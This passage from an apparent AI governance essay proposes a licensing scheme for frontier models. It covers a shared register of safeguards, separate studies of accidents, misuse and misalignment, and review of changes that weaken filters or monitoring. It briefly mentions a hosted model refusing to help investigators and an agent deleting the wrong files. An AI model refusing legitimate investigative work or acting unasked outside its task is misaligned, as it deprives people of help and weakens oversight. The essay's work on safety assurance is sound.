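- the results of capability tests
- a register of safeguards, listing the sources that each one protects against and anything it depends on
- a record of incidents and near misses.

The conditions of use matter because nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every possible task. Khlaaf recommends borrowing the term "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car is designed to drive. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city in the rain. Similarly, a licence might allow the hospital model to examine a customer's own network but not to run unattended with open internet access.

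Specialists would write three separate studies on top of the core:

| Study | Main question | Main evidence | Who sees the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | How often would the model cause the outcome by mistake? | Error rates in ordinary work, users' reports | Most staff, the regulator and, where possible, other developers |
| Misuse | Could the people in the state's threat statement cause it, with an account or stolen weights? | Attempts to get round the filters and to steal the weights | Cleared security staff, the regulator and the relevant state agency |
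| Misalignment | Would the model cause it unasked, and would anyone notice in time? | Tests of its behaviour, records of its work | Staff who oversee the model, the regulator and chosen outside evaluators |

Because the developer starts from the outcome, the analysis also covers accidents, which most current AI rules leave out. For example, the hospital group's own maintenance agent could cause the same five-day failure by deleting the wrong files.

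The authority would set a limit for each source of risk and would not accept an average across them. Where anyone can estimate the number of attempts, it could also limit the total, since three risks may each be tolerable but too large together. The authority would have to set these limits itself. Singhal objects that under current frameworks the developer judges itself by its own standards, and organising the file better would not fix that.

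#### Reviewing changes

A small group would review changes before they happened. It would include one person from each of the three studies and someone who runs the model day to day. Anyone planning a change would first answer a few screening questions, such as whether it switches off a safeguard, gives the model new access or lets more people reach the weights. Temporary tests would count as changes. If any answer was yes, the group would look up the safeguard in the register and consult the owners of everything that depended on it.

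In the hospital example, the register would show that monitoring relies on the filters. The group could allow the test on condition that somebody watched the runs directly. The developer would tell the authority before making any change that took a safeguard below the level in the licence. Johnson and Kelly suggest linking records electronically, so that a change to the record of a weakness also updates the records of the hazards connected with it. This would help, provided a person still decided how to respond.

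The emergency plan would be joint, and staff would start to contain the harm before they knew its cause, as WENRA recommends for nuclear plants. They would also need tools that work during an attack. Vectra AI warns that a hosted model may refuse to help investigators, and a group that reviewed filters only for their effect on criminals might overlook this.

#### What the public would see

The developer would publish the list of outcomes, the limits, the main capability scores and a general description of the safeguards. It would give the results for each source in broad bands, so readers could see which was weakest. It would withhold the wording that defeats a filter, how the weights are guarded and the details of the threat statement. The regulator would see all the evidence it needed to check the published bands.

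Even if the developer published only a broad band, a criminal could learn from it that stealing the weights was the best route. The regulator could let the developer delay publication while fixing the weakness, but only until a set date, because otherwise the developer might keep an embarrassing result secret indefinitely.

### Costs and possible objections

The reviews would take time. Suppose that a developer proposes 20 changes a week, that screening each one takes 15 minutes, and that two of them need four people for three hours:

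(20 × 0.25) + (2 × 4 × 3) = 29 hours of work a week

This is a small cost for a company that trains frontier models but could be a large one for a firm with ten employees. The authority could let a small firm use outside reviewers, or require fewer studies for a less capable model.

A mistake in the core would affect every study. If the hospitals' defences stopped 30 per cent of attempts, not the assumed 60, all three results would be too optimistic by the same factor. Three independent teams might have chosen different figures and noticed the disagreement. The authority could get some of this benefit by asking a second team to estimate the most important entries without seeing the first team's answers. The core would also be valuable to a thief, because it would show in one place which safeguards depend on which others.

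The developer also has limited control over some safeguards. It can warn the hospital group about flaws but cannot make the group repair them. Singhal argues that risk arises from everyone who deploys and uses a model, so nobody can establish safety by controlling the model alone. The developer's licence could require it to check its assumptions about customers and likely targets, but other laws would have to require hospitals to maintain their networks.

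There is little evidence yet that the design would work. In 2019 Johnson and Kelly described the benefits they expected but did not report a trial. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020), a later account of their framework, assumes that engineers design a system from a detailed formal model of its parts. Without such a model, deciding when the specialists should exchange information takes more work. Nobody has a model like this of how a neural network produces its behaviour, although a developer can describe the filters, accounts, networks and people around it.

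Two findings would count against a shared core. If teams using one merged analysis found more serious hazards than teams using a shared core, given the same system and the same time, the authority should prefer the merged analysis. If separate teams that met only once did as well as teams using a shared core, the core would not be worth maintaining.

The core would also lose much of its purpose if the sources had little in common. Capability tests in which people direct the model might be a poor guide to what it can do unasked, and most safeguards might work against only one source. The authority could check this after a year or two by counting the entries in the register that more than one study had used.

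The reviews might also become a formality. If the group approved several hundred changes without altering any, either the developer planned its changes unusually well or the group reviewed them carelessly. An inspector could find out which by submitting a test change with a known conflict, such as switching off a filter that the monitoring staff rely on, and seeing whether the group noticed.
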